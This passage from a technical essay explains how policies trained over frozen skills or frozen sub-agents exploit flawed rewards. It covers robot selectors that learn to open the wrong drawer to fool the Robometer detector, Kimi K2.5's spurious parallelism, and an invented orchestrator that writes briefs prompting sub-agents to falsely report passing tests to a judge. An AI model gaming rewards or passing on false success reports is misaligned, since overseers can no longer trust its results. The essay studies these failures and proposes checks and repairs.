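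Luo and colleagues had earlier trained the frozen policy with reinforcement learning against RoboReward, then on data weighted by Robometer's scores. In a test of that last update, wrong-drawer failures rose from 1 to 7 of 32. This earlier training may have contributed to the tendency that the selector exploited.

Two of the five drawer runs used GRPO and three used PPO. Wrong-drawer failures rose clearly in all five:

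| Run | Test executions | Successes, before → after Robometer | Wrong drawer, before → after Robometer | Successes after training on completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO 1 | 32 | 4 → 3 | 9 → 24 | 24 |
| PPO 2 | 32 | 11 → 2 | 4 → 28 | 19 |
| PPO 3 | 32 | 6 → 2 | 6 → 28 | 18 |
| GRPO 1 | 64 | 12 → 4 | 8 → 54 | 54 |
| GRPO 2 | 64 | 10 → 4 | 14 → 53 | 58 |

The fall in successes is statistically clear in three of these runs, but it could be due to chance in the first PPO run and the second GRPO run.

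Luo and colleagues ran 20 such experiments in total, including a second task and a second reward model. The second task was to stack a bright red cube on a block while ignoring a decoy cube, which was either blue or a similar red. Each stacking run counts as two settings, one for each decoy colour. The second reward model, LIV, scores how well the final image matches the instruction.

| Task and reward | Decoy | Settings where wrong-object failures clearly rose |
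|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | – | 5 of 5 |
| Drawer, LIV | – | 0 of 6 |
| Stacking, Robometer | similar red | 2 of 5 |
| Stacking, Robometer | blue | 0 of 5 |
| Stacking, LIV | similar red | 0 of 4 |
| Stacking, LIV | blue | 4 of 4 |

That makes 11 of 29 settings. With the blue decoy, training on Robometer added 31 to 41 successes per 64 executions. LIV didn't cause the exploit on the drawer task, but it hardly improved the success rate there either. Whether a detector is safe to train against therefore depends on the detector, the task and what the frozen policy tends to do.

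### When the detector also ends the episode

In these runs, Robometer only supplied the reward. In the training recipe that Liang and colleagues published, each step carries a penalty of 1 minus the predicted progress. When the success probability passes 0.6, that step has no penalty and the episode ends. Luo and colleagues applied this rule to 4,464 recorded executions from the five drawer runs. The success test fired on 89% of wrong-drawer failures, 73% of real successes and only 1.6% of other failures.

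The timing made the problem worse. On average, the test fired at step 236 of 300 for wrong-drawer failures and at step 295 for successes. If predicted progress stayed at 0.5, each step would subtract 0.5 from the return, so ending 59 steps sooner would raise the return by 29.5. Stopping early would also prevent the robot from going on to open the right drawer. With the threshold at 0.5 or 0.7, wrong-drawer failures still had higher returns than successes.

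If an engineer used this detector to decide when a frozen skill ends, the high-level policy could learn to trigger false positives, in addition to exploiting the timing of the skill's end.

### How optimisation shifts the outcomes

A standard formula describes how the mix of outcomes changes as training gets stronger. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the initial policy, a measure of how far behaviour has moved from where it started. If π<sub>0</sub>(τ) is the initial probability of an execution τ and r(τ) is its reward, the best policy gives it the probability

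$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Luo and colleagues call this an exponential tilt. A smaller β allows a stronger tilt towards high rewards. The new share of an outcome c, such as opening the wrong drawer, is

$$p_\beta(c)=p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}$$

In an invented case, a robot starts by opening the right drawer in 20% of executions, the wrong one in 15% and neither in 65%. The detector scores these outcomes at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1. With β at 1, the three weights are

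$$0.20\,e^{0.6}=0.364,\qquad 0.15\,e^{0.7}=0.302,\qquad 0.65\,e^{0.1}=0.718$$

Dividing each by their sum, 1.385, gives the second row of this table:

| Strength of optimisation | Right drawer | Wrong drawer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 15% | 65% |
| β = 1 | 26% | 22% | 52% |
| β = 0.2 | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| β = 0.05 | 15% | 85% | 0% |

At first, openings of both the correct and the wrong drawer replace executions in which neither opens, so the success rate doubles. Then openings of the wrong drawer, which score higher, replace openings of the correct one, and the success rate falls below its starting level. An engineer who checked only the success rate at β = 0.2 would conclude that training was going well.

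Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common when its average reward exceeds the overall average, which is 0.29 here. A detector that ranks successes highest can therefore make a wrong outcome more common. If the wrong drawer scored 0.5 instead of 0.7, its share would still rise to 26% at β = 0.2, then fall to 9% at β = 0.05.

Luo and colleagues saw both patterns. In the GRPO drawer runs, the selector concentrated on the highest-scoring noise sequences and successes fell (last row of the table). In another experiment, they retrained a whole diffusion policy against Robometer, starting from a version that no learned reward had influenced. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on true completion instead raised successes by 13.9 points and changed wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, within the margin of error.

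The formula suits the drawer selector especially well, because there are just 24 alternatives and the scene is always the same. The best selector gives sequence k a probability proportional to exp(r̄<sub>k</sub>/β), where r̄<sub>k</sub> is that sequence's average reward. The formula is an approximation for stacking, where the selector also used the initial image. Across 26 settings on both tasks, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for successes. Luo and colleagues chose β to match the reward gain each run had reached, so these predictions weren't pure forecasts.

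### Why good overall accuracy hid the fault

A common measure of a detector is its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on 512 executions of the diffusion policy that no learned reward had influenced.

But 352 of the 424 failures were ordinary ones, such as failing to open any drawer far enough, and only 72 involved the wrong drawer. Robometer separated successes from ordinary failures with an AUROC of 0.914, and from wrong-drawer failures with an AUROC of just 0.539. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

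$$0.17\times0.539+0.83\times0.914=0.850$$

The mix of failures changes once a policy trains against the detector. In the 4,464 executions from the selector runs, 46% of failures involved the wrong drawer. Robometer still separated successes from ordinary failures (AUROC 0.951), but it usually ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes (AUROC 0.195), which brought its overall AUROC down to 0.603. These executions came from a different policy and drawer layout, so the mix of failures doesn't explain the whole drop.

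Luo and colleagues also changed the instruction while keeping the video the same. When the new instruction was "pick up the cup", Robometer's scores fell almost to zero. When it was "open the top drawer", Robometer scored executions that opened the middle drawer higher on average (0.747) than those that opened the top one (0.602). Its scores distinguished the type of task but not the drawer named in the instruction. RoboReward had the same weakness.

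Liang and colleagues had tried to teach Robometer to use the instruction by training it on pairs of videos from different tasks, with the progress target set to zero for the video that didn't match. In their tests, it picked the matching video from such a pair 97.6% of the time. But telling a drawer from a cup is much easier than telling one drawer from another, so Luo and colleagues recommend also training detectors on examples in which the robot does the right action to the wrong object.

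### Checking the reward before training

The tilt formula suggests a test that engineers can do before they train anything:

1. Run the initial policy once on a set of test episodes.
2. Label each execution as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every execution with the detector.
4. Compare the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the executions they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

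Luo and colleagues chose each comparison group based on which executions the failure would replace. On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure could replace any other execution, so they compared its score with the average score of all the others. In stacking, the initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the target, and they compared the decoy's score with the score for a correct stack.

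Luo and colleagues tried the check in nine studies, retraining the whole diffusion policy in each instead of a selector. The check predicted the direction correctly every time, and in seven studies they made the prediction before training. In one stacking arrangement, Robometer gave decoy stacks an average of 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55. The check predicted that decoy stacks would become more common, and they went from 20% to 69% of executions. When the researchers swapped the two cubes' positions, the check predicted no rise, and training eliminated decoy stacks.

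The check used between 120 and 512 executions, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Without a simulator, a person would have to label the videos. The main limitation is that somebody has to know which kind of failure to look for. Averaging over all failures would have hidden the drawer problem, because most failures scored low.

Luo and colleagues found the same warning sign when they scored videos of the initial policy on a real robot. Wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all executions.

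### Repairing the reward

One fix is to multiply Robometer's score by the output of a verifier, a small classifier that predicts whether this particular task has succeeded. For the drawer task, Luo and colleagues trained the verifier on 384 labelled executions, 91 of them successes. Many of the executions came from policies that had already trained against a learned reward, so the verifier could learn from earlier exploits, much as VICE does.

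With the combined reward, the frozen-policy selector reached 56 and 52 successes out of 64 in the two GRPO runs, with no wrong-drawer failures. The verifier alone did about as well, with 55 and 53 successes, so Robometer added no reliable benefit. Most of the improvement came from the verifier's labels, and a new task needs new ones. For stacking, Luo and colleagues used one verifier with 456 labels and another with 2,536.

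Their other repair needs no labels. After each execution, the system copies the simulator's state and returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position. It then renders the eight frames again and gives them to Robometer. If the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its original position, so the robot gets no credit for moving it. On the drawer task, this lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

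When Luo and colleagues retrained the whole diffusion policy on this re-rendered reward, successes rose by 14.1 percentage points. Wrong-drawer failures changed by 1.9 points, which was within the margin of error and similar to the result for true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had encouraged stacking the decoy, the success rate rose from 19% to 82%, and the robot never stacked the decoy in the final tests.

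Simpler changes didn't work. Rendering the frames again without resetting the objects left between 47 and 91 decoy stacks in 128 executions. Giving no reward when an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm also failed on the drawer task, because the initial policy had moved another drawer by more than that in 85 of its 88 successes. Training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 in 512 executions.

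Luo and colleagues then took the retrained policies from simulation to a real robot arm and ran 120 trials for each row of this table:

| Training reward | Opened the middle drawer | Wrong-drawer failure |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Re-rendered Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The re-rendered reward reduced wrong-drawer failures by 13.3 ± 10 points compared with ordinary Robometer, with about the same success rate. All training took place in simulation. A robot learning in a real kitchen has no simulator state to copy, so it would need another way to produce the altered images.

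The repair also targets only one kind of false positive. It leaves the robot's arm where it was, so it wouldn't help with a detector that reports success whenever the gripper hides the tray. It could penalise correct behaviour if a task required moving an object not named in the instruction, such as taking the lid off a pot before putting corn in it.

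## Language-model orchestrators trained over frozen sub-agents

Some language-model agents have the same two layers as the robots. The high-level policy is an orchestrator, a language model that divides a task into parts and delegates them to other model instances, called sub-agents. Each sub-agent receives a written brief and returns a written report. If developers train only the orchestrator, the frozen sub-agents and their faults are part of its environment, as frozen skills are for a robot's high-level policy.

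*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot AI, describes the training of such a system, called Agent Swarm. The orchestrator decides when to create sub-agents, how many, and what each should do. The sub-agents work in parallel and return only the relevant results, not the full record of their work.

### Why the sub-agents stay frozen

The Kimi Team gives two reasons for not training the orchestrator and sub-agents together: joint training is unstable, and the final answer is weak evidence of how well any single sub-agent performed. If nineteen sub-agents do good work and one makes a mistake, the answer may be wrong, and training all twenty on that result would penalise the good work. The answer can also be correct despite a sub-agent's poor work.

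The sub-agents therefore run on fixed checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through its training. Training updates only the orchestrator and treats the sub-agents' reports as observations. To save computation, the team started with small sub-agents and switched to larger ones later. This has the same effect as replacing a robot's skill library, because if the orchestrator had learned to rely on a small model's quirks, some of those quirks would be gone.

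Other developers train both layers. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) updates the orchestrator and the sub-agents together and divides credit according to how much each sub-agent's report contributed.

### Serial collapse and spurious parallelism

The orchestrator's reward in *Kimi K2.5* has three terms:

$$r=\lambda_1\,r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2\,r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term, r<sub>perf</sub>, measures how well the system did the task. The other two are auxiliary rewards, each meant to prevent a particular failure.

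The term r<sub>parallel</sub> rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, to prevent serial collapse, in which the orchestrator stops delegating and does everything itself. An orchestrator new to delegation will probably write poor briefs, so it may get more reward at first by working alone. Training then makes delegation rarer, and the orchestrator never gets enough practice to delegate well.

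Rewarding the orchestrator for creating sub-agents encourages what the Kimi Team calls spurious parallelism. The orchestrator creates many sub-agents without dividing the work meaningfully, which raises the measured parallelism but does little for the task. The team describes this as reward hacking. The reward term r<sub>finish</sub> is meant to prevent it by rewarding the share of subtasks that sub-agents complete.

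In this invented example, the orchestrator has to collect facts about 100 companies. Both λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> are 0.5 when in use.

| What the orchestrator does | r<sub>perf</sub> | r<sub>parallel</sub> | r<sub>finish</sub> | Total without r<sub>finish</sub> | Total with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gives 10 sub-agents 10 companies each | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 1.25 |
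| Gives 20 sub-agents vague, overlapping briefs | 0.38 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Asks 20 sub-agents for today's date | 0.38 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 1.38 |

Without the finish term, the orchestrator gets slightly more reward for assigning vague subtasks than for dividing the work sensibly. Adding the term reverses this, because sub-agents rarely complete vague subtasks. But they always complete trivial ones, so the orchestrator now gets the most reward for assigning trivial subtasks, such as asking twenty sub-agents for the date.

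The Kimi Team gradually lowers λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> to zero during training, so by the end only the task reward counts. In the example, the totals then equal the r<sub>perf</sub> column, and the sensible division scores highest. The auxiliary terms are needed only until the orchestrator delegates well enough that delegating raises the task reward. If they lasted too long, the orchestrator might settle on asking for the date and rarely try anything else, and it would then have to relearn how to divide the work.

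Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, argues that if a reward is strong enough to get delegation started, the orchestrator will exploit it by the end of training. That claim seems too strong, since exploitation also depends on the size of the reward's weight. In the example without r<sub>finish</sub>, the sensible division beats both kinds of padding whenever λ<sub>1</sub> is below 0.44. But developers don't know these numbers in advance, and Zhang found no method that adjusts the weights automatically.

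### Measuring time by the slowest sub-agent

The Kimi Team also changed how it counts steps. In each stage t of a run, the orchestrator takes some steps of its own and may start a group of sub-agents. Only the slowest member of the group counts:

$$\text{CriticalSteps}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}+\max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big)$$

Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start four sub-agents, which take 8, 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage has 31 critical steps, although the system takes 61 in total. Splitting the longest subtask into two 15-step halves would reduce the critical steps to 16, but adding ten one-step sub-agents would leave them at 31.

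The team limits critical steps in both training and evaluation, which encourages the orchestrator to divide long subtasks. Useless sub-agents don't help it stay within the limit, but they add no critical steps if they finish before the slowest sub-agent.

The training tasks also encourage delegation. Many require searching numerous independent sources or reading long documents, which a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit. The prompts contain no instruction to delegate, so the orchestrator has to learn that delegation helps.

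### What Moonshot AI has and hasn't disclosed

The evidence for serial collapse and spurious parallelism is the company's own account of its training. The company explains both failures but doesn't report how often they occurred or how much each auxiliary term reduced them. Zhang notes that the company hasn't published the schedule for lowering the weights, or enough detail on the optimiser, data and ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) to reproduce the method.

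The published results suggest that the final system delegates usefully. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the Kimi Team reports 78.4% for Agent Swarm and 60.6% for the same model working alone. On WideSearch, which tests broad information gathering, the swarm scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7%, and the swarm reached a given level of performance 3 to 4.5 times faster. An orchestrator that only padded its count of sub-agents would be unlikely to produce these gains. But these results compare a swarm with a single agent, so they don't show whether training needed the auxiliary rewards.

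The scale figures also come from the company. Kimi's announcement of K2.5 gives a maximum of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives a maximum of 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for the later K2.6. These limits on size don't measure how much of the work is useful.

*SwarmBench* (2026), an outside evaluation, prompted various models to act as orchestrators and measured how many sub-agents each ran at once and how much time this saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once on average, but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. This result shows why a count of active sub-agents is a poor measure of useful delegation. It isn't evidence of reward hacking, since a model can divide work inefficiently for many reasons.

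### An orchestrator that stopped using tools

Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, report a failure that resembles serial collapse. They trained ParaManager, a 4-billion-parameter orchestrator that calls larger models and tools such as a code interpreter. When they began reinforcement learning directly from the base model, it drifted into answering in a single turn without using tools.

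They argue that the untrained orchestrator rarely wrote calls that the system could execute. Most runs ended in errors and got little reward, so avoiding tools became the stable choice. This differs from the Kimi Team's account, in which the orchestrator can delegate but gets more reward by working alone. A bonus for delegation would do little to help a model that can't yet write a valid call.

Yuan and colleagues first trained the orchestrator on 4,470 successful example runs. They prioritized runs in which the orchestrator had recovered from a failed call, for instance by correcting the call's format or switching tools. Reinforcement learning then started from a model that could already delegate.

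When the orchestrator ends a run, a separate model, GPT-OSS-20B, writes the final answer from the record so far. This setup may also have encouraged early stopping. If the collapsed runs also used GPT-OSS-20B, an orchestrator that stopped at once would still have had a capable model answer the question. Yuan and colleagues don't suggest this explanation, and their experiment doesn't test it.

They also reward delegation. Their reward gives up to 1 point each for a correct answer, correct format, diversity and efficiency. Half of the diversity reward requires an average of at least 1.25 calls per round, and the other half requires at least three different tools. If format and efficiency are perfect, a correct answer with no delegation earns 3 points, the same as a wrong answer with enough delegation. Calls beyond the thresholds earn nothing more, which limits the incentive.

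There is some evidence that delegation was useful in this case. Yuan and colleagues found that ParaManager averaged 70.5% across eight benchmarks, compared with 66.5% when it had to run its calls one at a time. The parallel version used about 18% more tokens on the mathematics tasks, so extra computation may account for part of its advantage.

### Rewarding plans that can run

*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) rewards the form of a plan instead of the number of sub-agents. Its orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, writes a plan for reaching it and assigns every step to a frozen model. The plan also lists which steps depend on the results of others, so independent steps can run in parallel.

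For plans, the completeness reward is 1 if the plan meets all of these conditions and 0 otherwise:

- It contains every required field.
- Its steps don't depend on each other in a circle.
- Each step names an available model.
- Running it produces a result for the intermediate goal.

This reward has a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for task performance, but removing it had a large effect:

| Check | With completeness reward | Without |
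|---|---|---|
| Valid format | 100% | 74.3% |
| Valid dependencies | 96.3% | 62.1% |
| Valid choice of models | 100% | 85.7% |
| Executable plan | 95.4% | 60.4% |

A plan that can't run also gives the orchestrator no information about how well it divided the work. Without the completeness reward, about two in five plans failed this way. ParaManager had a similar problem at the start of training, but here a small reward for valid plans was enough to keep most of them running.

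A plan still passes the completeness reward when a sub-agent returns a confident but wrong result, because the reward doesn't measure whether the work is complete. An orchestrator can't earn more of this reward by adding sub-agents, since each plan earns at most 1. It could more easily game the reward by writing very short plans with little that could go wrong, but the performance reward would discourage this whenever a short plan failed the task.

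Liu and colleagues also discourage waste with a cost reward. The system returns to the same point in a run, tries different decisions and gives more reward to those that lead to lower costs. Removing this reward raised token costs by 24 to 82%. Unlike the critical-steps count, the cost reward penalises useless sub-agents even when they finish quickly.

Their orchestrator ran between 16.7% and 40.4% of its calls in parallel without any bonus for parallelism. But delegation was partly built into the design, since every step of a plan has to go to another model. Agent Swarm's orchestrator is free to use tools directly, so this result doesn't show that Agent Swarm could have done without its own bonus.

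### Exploiting the sub-agents themselves

Spurious parallelism can occur even when the sub-agents are perfectly reliable, because the flaw is in the bonus for creating them. An orchestrator could instead exploit a defect in the sub-agents to earn the main task reward, and lowering the auxiliary reward weights to zero wouldn't prevent that.

In an invented example, an orchestrator has to get a software bug fixed, and a judge model decides the reward by reading the orchestrator's final report. The frozen coding sub-agent runs the tests and reports the results accurately if its brief calls for test results, but it has a defect that often makes it claim the tests passed without running them if the brief calls for a short summary for a manager.

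| Brief | Bug fixed | Sub-agent reports success | Reward if the judge believes the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for test results | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Asks for a summary for a manager | 30% | 90% | 0.9 |

Training favours the second brief, although it leads to fewer bug fixes. The orchestrator only has to learn that briefs with this wording get higher reward. It doesn't need to represent the report as false or intend to deceive anyone.

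This exploit works only if the check accepts the false report. If the reward came from running the tests, the second brief would earn 0.3. The Kimi Team uses rule-based checks for tasks with verifiable answers and judge models for more general tasks. Judge models can have false positives, as the robots' success detectors do. The orchestrator may also have little reason to doubt a report, because it doesn't receive the full record of the sub-agent's work.

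An auxiliary reward can strengthen the incentive to exploit the same defect. The Kimi Team says that r<sub>finish</sub> rewards successful completion of subtasks, but its definition gives no rule for judging success. Zhang describes it as rewarding sub-agents for reaching termination. If a subtask counts as finished whenever a sub-agent says so, an orchestrator can raise its finish rate by choosing briefs that lead sub-agents to falsely claim completion.

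None of these 2026 papers describes a measured case of an orchestrator learning to exploit a frozen sub-agent's defect. Zhang's survey, which covers 84 papers, systems and benchmarks, lists five recurring forms of reward hacking:

- creating useless sub-agents to appear more parallel;
- contributing little while sharing the team's reward;
- padding messages to please a judge;
- making unnecessary tool calls;
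- drifting together with a judge from the same model family, until its scores mean little.

A frozen sub-agent's weights don't change, so it can't learn to do less work while still sharing the reward. Its earlier training may still have taught it to skip work, and an orchestrator could learn to exploit this.

If an orchestrator depends heavily on quirks of its sub-agents, replacing them will probably hurt its performance. Two orchestrators did well after such a change, which is some indirect evidence against heavy dependence. Liu and colleagues trained theirs with one model as the executor and then tested it with a stronger one, GPT-5-mini. Its score on GAIA, a test of general assistants, rose from 20.5% to 45.7%, and it still outperformed the other methods. ParaManager also worked well with three larger models that it had not used in training. But these tests wouldn't detect reliance on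 a defect that the old and new models share, such as a tendency to claim success too readily.

A direct test would compare sub-agents' reports with their actual work, before and after training the orchestrator. If false claims and reward both rose while the sub-agents completed less work, that would document the exploit. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) would be a good system to test. It uses feedback from sub-agents to train the orchestrator, so a false report could affect training directly, even if the final answer earned no reward.

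## Why frozen skills open some routes to reward and close others

Freezing a library of skills adds no behaviour that was previously out of reach. Skills can only produce primitive actions, and a flat policy can produce the same ones, so a flat policy with enough memory could do whatever a chain of skills does to the world. This is an objection to the seemingly obvious explanation that frozen skills cause these exploits.

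### What a flat policy can copy

The flat policy needs memory because the same state can call for different actions. Suppose one skill walks to the end of a corridor and another walks back. Halfway along, the robot's next step depends on which skill is running, which its position doesn't show. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) describes a hierarchical policy as keeping a stack, like a computer program, to list the subroutines that are currently running. The next action depends on the stack as well as the state.

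To copy a chain of skills, give a flat policy a memory m that records the running skill o(m) and everything that has happened since it began. Whenever that skill would end, the flat policy draws the next one with the same probabilities as the high-level policy. It then acts as the skill would:

$$\pi_{\text{flat}}(a\mid s,m)=\pi_{o(m)}(a\mid s,m)$$

At every step, the two agents have the same chance of taking each action, so they have the same chance of producing any sequence of states and actions. Write Π<sub>skills</sub> for the behaviours that a library allows, Π<sub>flat</sub> for the behaviours of flat policies with memory, and J for expected reward. The first set lies inside the second, so

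$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\text{flat}}}J(\pi)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\text{skills}}}J(\pi)$$

This holds for every reward that depends only on states and actions, including flawed ones. It also holds for continuous commands and noise inputs, as long as the memory can store them. If the agent observes the full state, a flat policy can match the expected reward without memory by randomising its actions in the right proportions.

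The argument is mathematically sound. But it covers only which behaviours are possible and the highest reward any of them can earn, and training may never find the behaviour that earns the most. The argument also assumes that both agents earn the same reward for the same actions, which isn't always true.

### Checks that come with the skills

The wiping robot earned its reward when the wipe skill had ended by its own termination condition and the sponge was in the bowl. A flat policy has no wipe skill, so it could never earn that reward, and the designer would have to write a different one. Similarly, the designer's program for the cube robot checked the cube's position only when a skill ended. A flat policy has no skills to end, so it couldn't choose when the check happened in this way.

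A designer could recreate the wiping exploit for a flat policy. If the same classifier ran on the flat agent's observations at every step, and the reward depended on whether it had fired, raising the arm above the right-hand edge of the table would work just as well. The exploit therefore comes from the classifier and the decision to reward its output, not from freezing the skills.

Skills give designers a reason to build more classifiers. Suppose a library has ten skills, and each skill's termination classifier has an independent 5% chance of containing an error that a policy can exploit. The chance that at least one classifier has such an error is about 40%, compared with 5% for a flat policy with a single, equally reliable check on the finished task. These errors matter only if the classifier contributes to the reward or ends a skill at a useful moment.

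### Finding an odd outcome by chance

Skills can also make an exploit much easier to find. Suppose the exploit requires one particular sequence of three calls from a library of four skills. There are 4³ = 64 possible sequences, so an agent that chooses at random performs the right one in about one episode in 64. If the three calls take 20 steps in total and a flat agent has five actions to choose from at each step, it has

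$$5^{20}\approx 9.5\times10^{13}$$

possible sequences. At a million episodes a second, it would take about three years on average to perform any particular one.

That comparison overstates the gap, because many action sequences have the same effect. On an open grid where the five actions are four moves and standing still, the 9.5 × 10¹³ possible sequences end on only 841 squares. Random actions end on the square four steps to the right of the start about 0.7% of the time, roughly half as often as the other agent finds its sequence of skills. But only one sequence ends 20 steps to the right, so random actions have a 1 in 9.5 × 10¹³ chance of ending there. Skills therefore help most with outcomes that need sustained, coordinated movement, such as moving the swimmer out of the small area it covered with random actions.

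Many exploits need less coordination than that. A flat agent may knock a cup off a ledge with a random swing of the arm long before it happens to grasp the cup, carry it and put it down. In the cup example, random skill calls produced a reward by pushing about nineteen times as often as by the intended chain. For a flat agent, the ratio could be far higher. Skills make both the exploit and the intended behaviour easier to find, and they lower the ratio if they help the intended behaviour more.

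Designers can also add the primitive actions to the library as one-step options. Dietterich reports that Sutton and colleagues' learning method then converges to the best policy overall, but that the longer options may slow learning. Adding five primitive actions to four skills raises the number of possible three-call sequences from 64 to 729, so a random agent would perform any given chain of three skills, intended or not, about eleven times less often.

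### A flaw that training leaves alone

A frozen skill never changes, so its flaw works the same way on every call, and each call makes the high-level policy's estimate of the flaw's value more accurate.

A robot used the carry skill that drops heavy loads to stop a can from rolling off a table. If engineers kept training the skill to hold on to its load, it would drop loads less often. The high-level policy would then lose the reward it had learned to earn from the drops and would have to find another source. Freezing the skill preserves the drops, so the policy can keep exploiting them.

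But freezing a skill also stops its flaws from getting worse. Suppose a carry skill hits a switch with the robot's elbow in 5% of calls, and the switch triggers the task reward. If no command to the skill makes this more likely, the high-level policy can only call the skill repeatedly until it hits the switch. Over twenty calls, the chance of at least one hit is 64%. If the task reward also trained the skill, or trained a flat policy that sometimes hit the switch, the robot could learn to hit it every time. Unfreezing a skill removes an exploit only if the reward that trains the skill discourages that exploit. Training both layers on the flawed task reward would probably make the exploit more frequent.

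### When the intended route is closed

The containment argument is about the highest measured reward in each of two sets of behaviours. Whether training favours an exploit depends on how the exploit compares with the intended behaviour within one set. The table adds invented figures for flat policies to the cup example.

| What the robot has | Value of placing the cup | Value of knocking it into the tray | What training favours |
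|---|---|---|---|
| The first frozen library | 0.576 | 0.70 | knocking |
| A flat policy that can do both well | 0.95 | 0.90 | placing |
| A flat policy that can knock very precisely | 0.95 | 0.98 | knocking |
| The frozen library without the push skill | 0.576 | 0 | placing |

The first two rows are consistent with the containment argument, since the flat policy does better on both measures. Yet only the frozen library leads to the exploit, because its weak skills lower the value of placing the cup more than that of knocking it off. The best answer to the objection is that a flat policy can reach every exploit the skills can, but it can also reach better versions of the intended behaviour, which may earn more than the exploit. The third row shows that greater control doesn't always help, because it can improve the exploit too.

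Clear experimental examples of a closed route leading to an exploit are hard to find. The snake-like robot with the weak backward motion had a closed route but no available exploit, and it failed. In the drawer experiments, the intended route was open, since selectors trained on true completion usually opened the right drawer.

### Good skills that don't fit the task

A skill can close the intended route to reward even if it does its own job perfectly. Dietterich's MAXQ method illustrates why. A programmer divides a task into subtasks and gives each one a termination rule, a list of actions or other subtasks it may call, and a pseudo-reward. The pseudo-reward is an extra reward, used only during training, that rates the states in which the subtask can end.

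Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid that must fetch a passenger and deliver them. Every action costs 1, and a delivery earns 20. When subtask i calls subtask a in state s, the value of the call has two parts:

$$Q(i,s,a)=V(a,s)+C(i,s,a)$$

V is the reward the agent collects while a runs, and C is the reward it collects afterwards while finishing i. If the taxi is one square from its passenger, fetching them takes one move and one pickup, so V is −2. Delivery then takes seven moves and one putdown, so C is 20 − 8 = 12, and the call is worth −2 + 12 = 10.

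Training the fetching subtask by itself improves V but accounts for C only as far as the pseudo-reward reflects it. This does no harm in the taxi example, because fetching a given passenger always ends in the same state, with the passenger on board at the pickup point. Dietterich explains that earlier researchers overlooked the problem because they studied subtasks that could end in only one state.

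The problem appears in a second example, where a robot has to leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room. Each move carries a penalty of 1. Getting from the door to the goal adds a penalty of 2 from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. If the pseudo-reward is zero at both doors, the exit subtask learns to take the nearer door. Suppose the robot is three moves from the lower door and five from the upper. It leaves by the lower door for a total penalty of 9, compared with 7 by the upper door. The subtask makes this mistake whenever the lower door is nearer by fewer than four moves.

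Dietterich uses two terms to describe what went wrong:

- A policy is recursively optimal if each subtask does as well as possible by its own rewards, given the policies of the subtasks it calls.
- A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward of any policy that the hierarchy allows.

The robot that takes the nearest door is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal, because a different exit policy would fit the same hierarchy and earn more reward. Setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 and −6 would fix this, but the programmer would have to know what each end state is worth to the rest of the task. Dean and Lin's 1995 method starts from guesses at these values and corrects them by solving the whole problem repeatedly. It reaches hierarchical optimality, but it isn't always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy.

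The corrected values would also suit only this pair of rooms. Dietterich aims for recursive optimality because it lets a programmer solve each subtask once and reuse the solution in other tasks. Engineers who freeze a skill library make the same tradeoff. An exit skill that takes the nearest door is ideal in a building where both doors are equally useful, but it can lead the agent the wrong way when one door is better for the task.

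Once the exit skill is frozen, the best policy the hierarchy allows is the best way of calling the skills as they are. Sutton and colleagues' learning method finds this policy for a fixed set of options. But a hierarchically optimal policy can still push cups off ledges, because Dietterich's hierarchical and recursive optimality both concern measured reward, not what the designer wanted.

Termination rules can cause a stranger failure. Suppose the robot can also move back west, and the programmer defines the second room's subtask as complete when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. A door is usually closer than the goal, so the robot moves back and forth between the two rooms forever, even though both subtasks succeed every time. In Dietterich's example, each move still gives a reward of −1, so the loop is a bug that gains the robot nothing. It would be an exploit if a designer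 gave the high-level policy a bonus for every successful skill call.

### Small libraries that leave an exploit out

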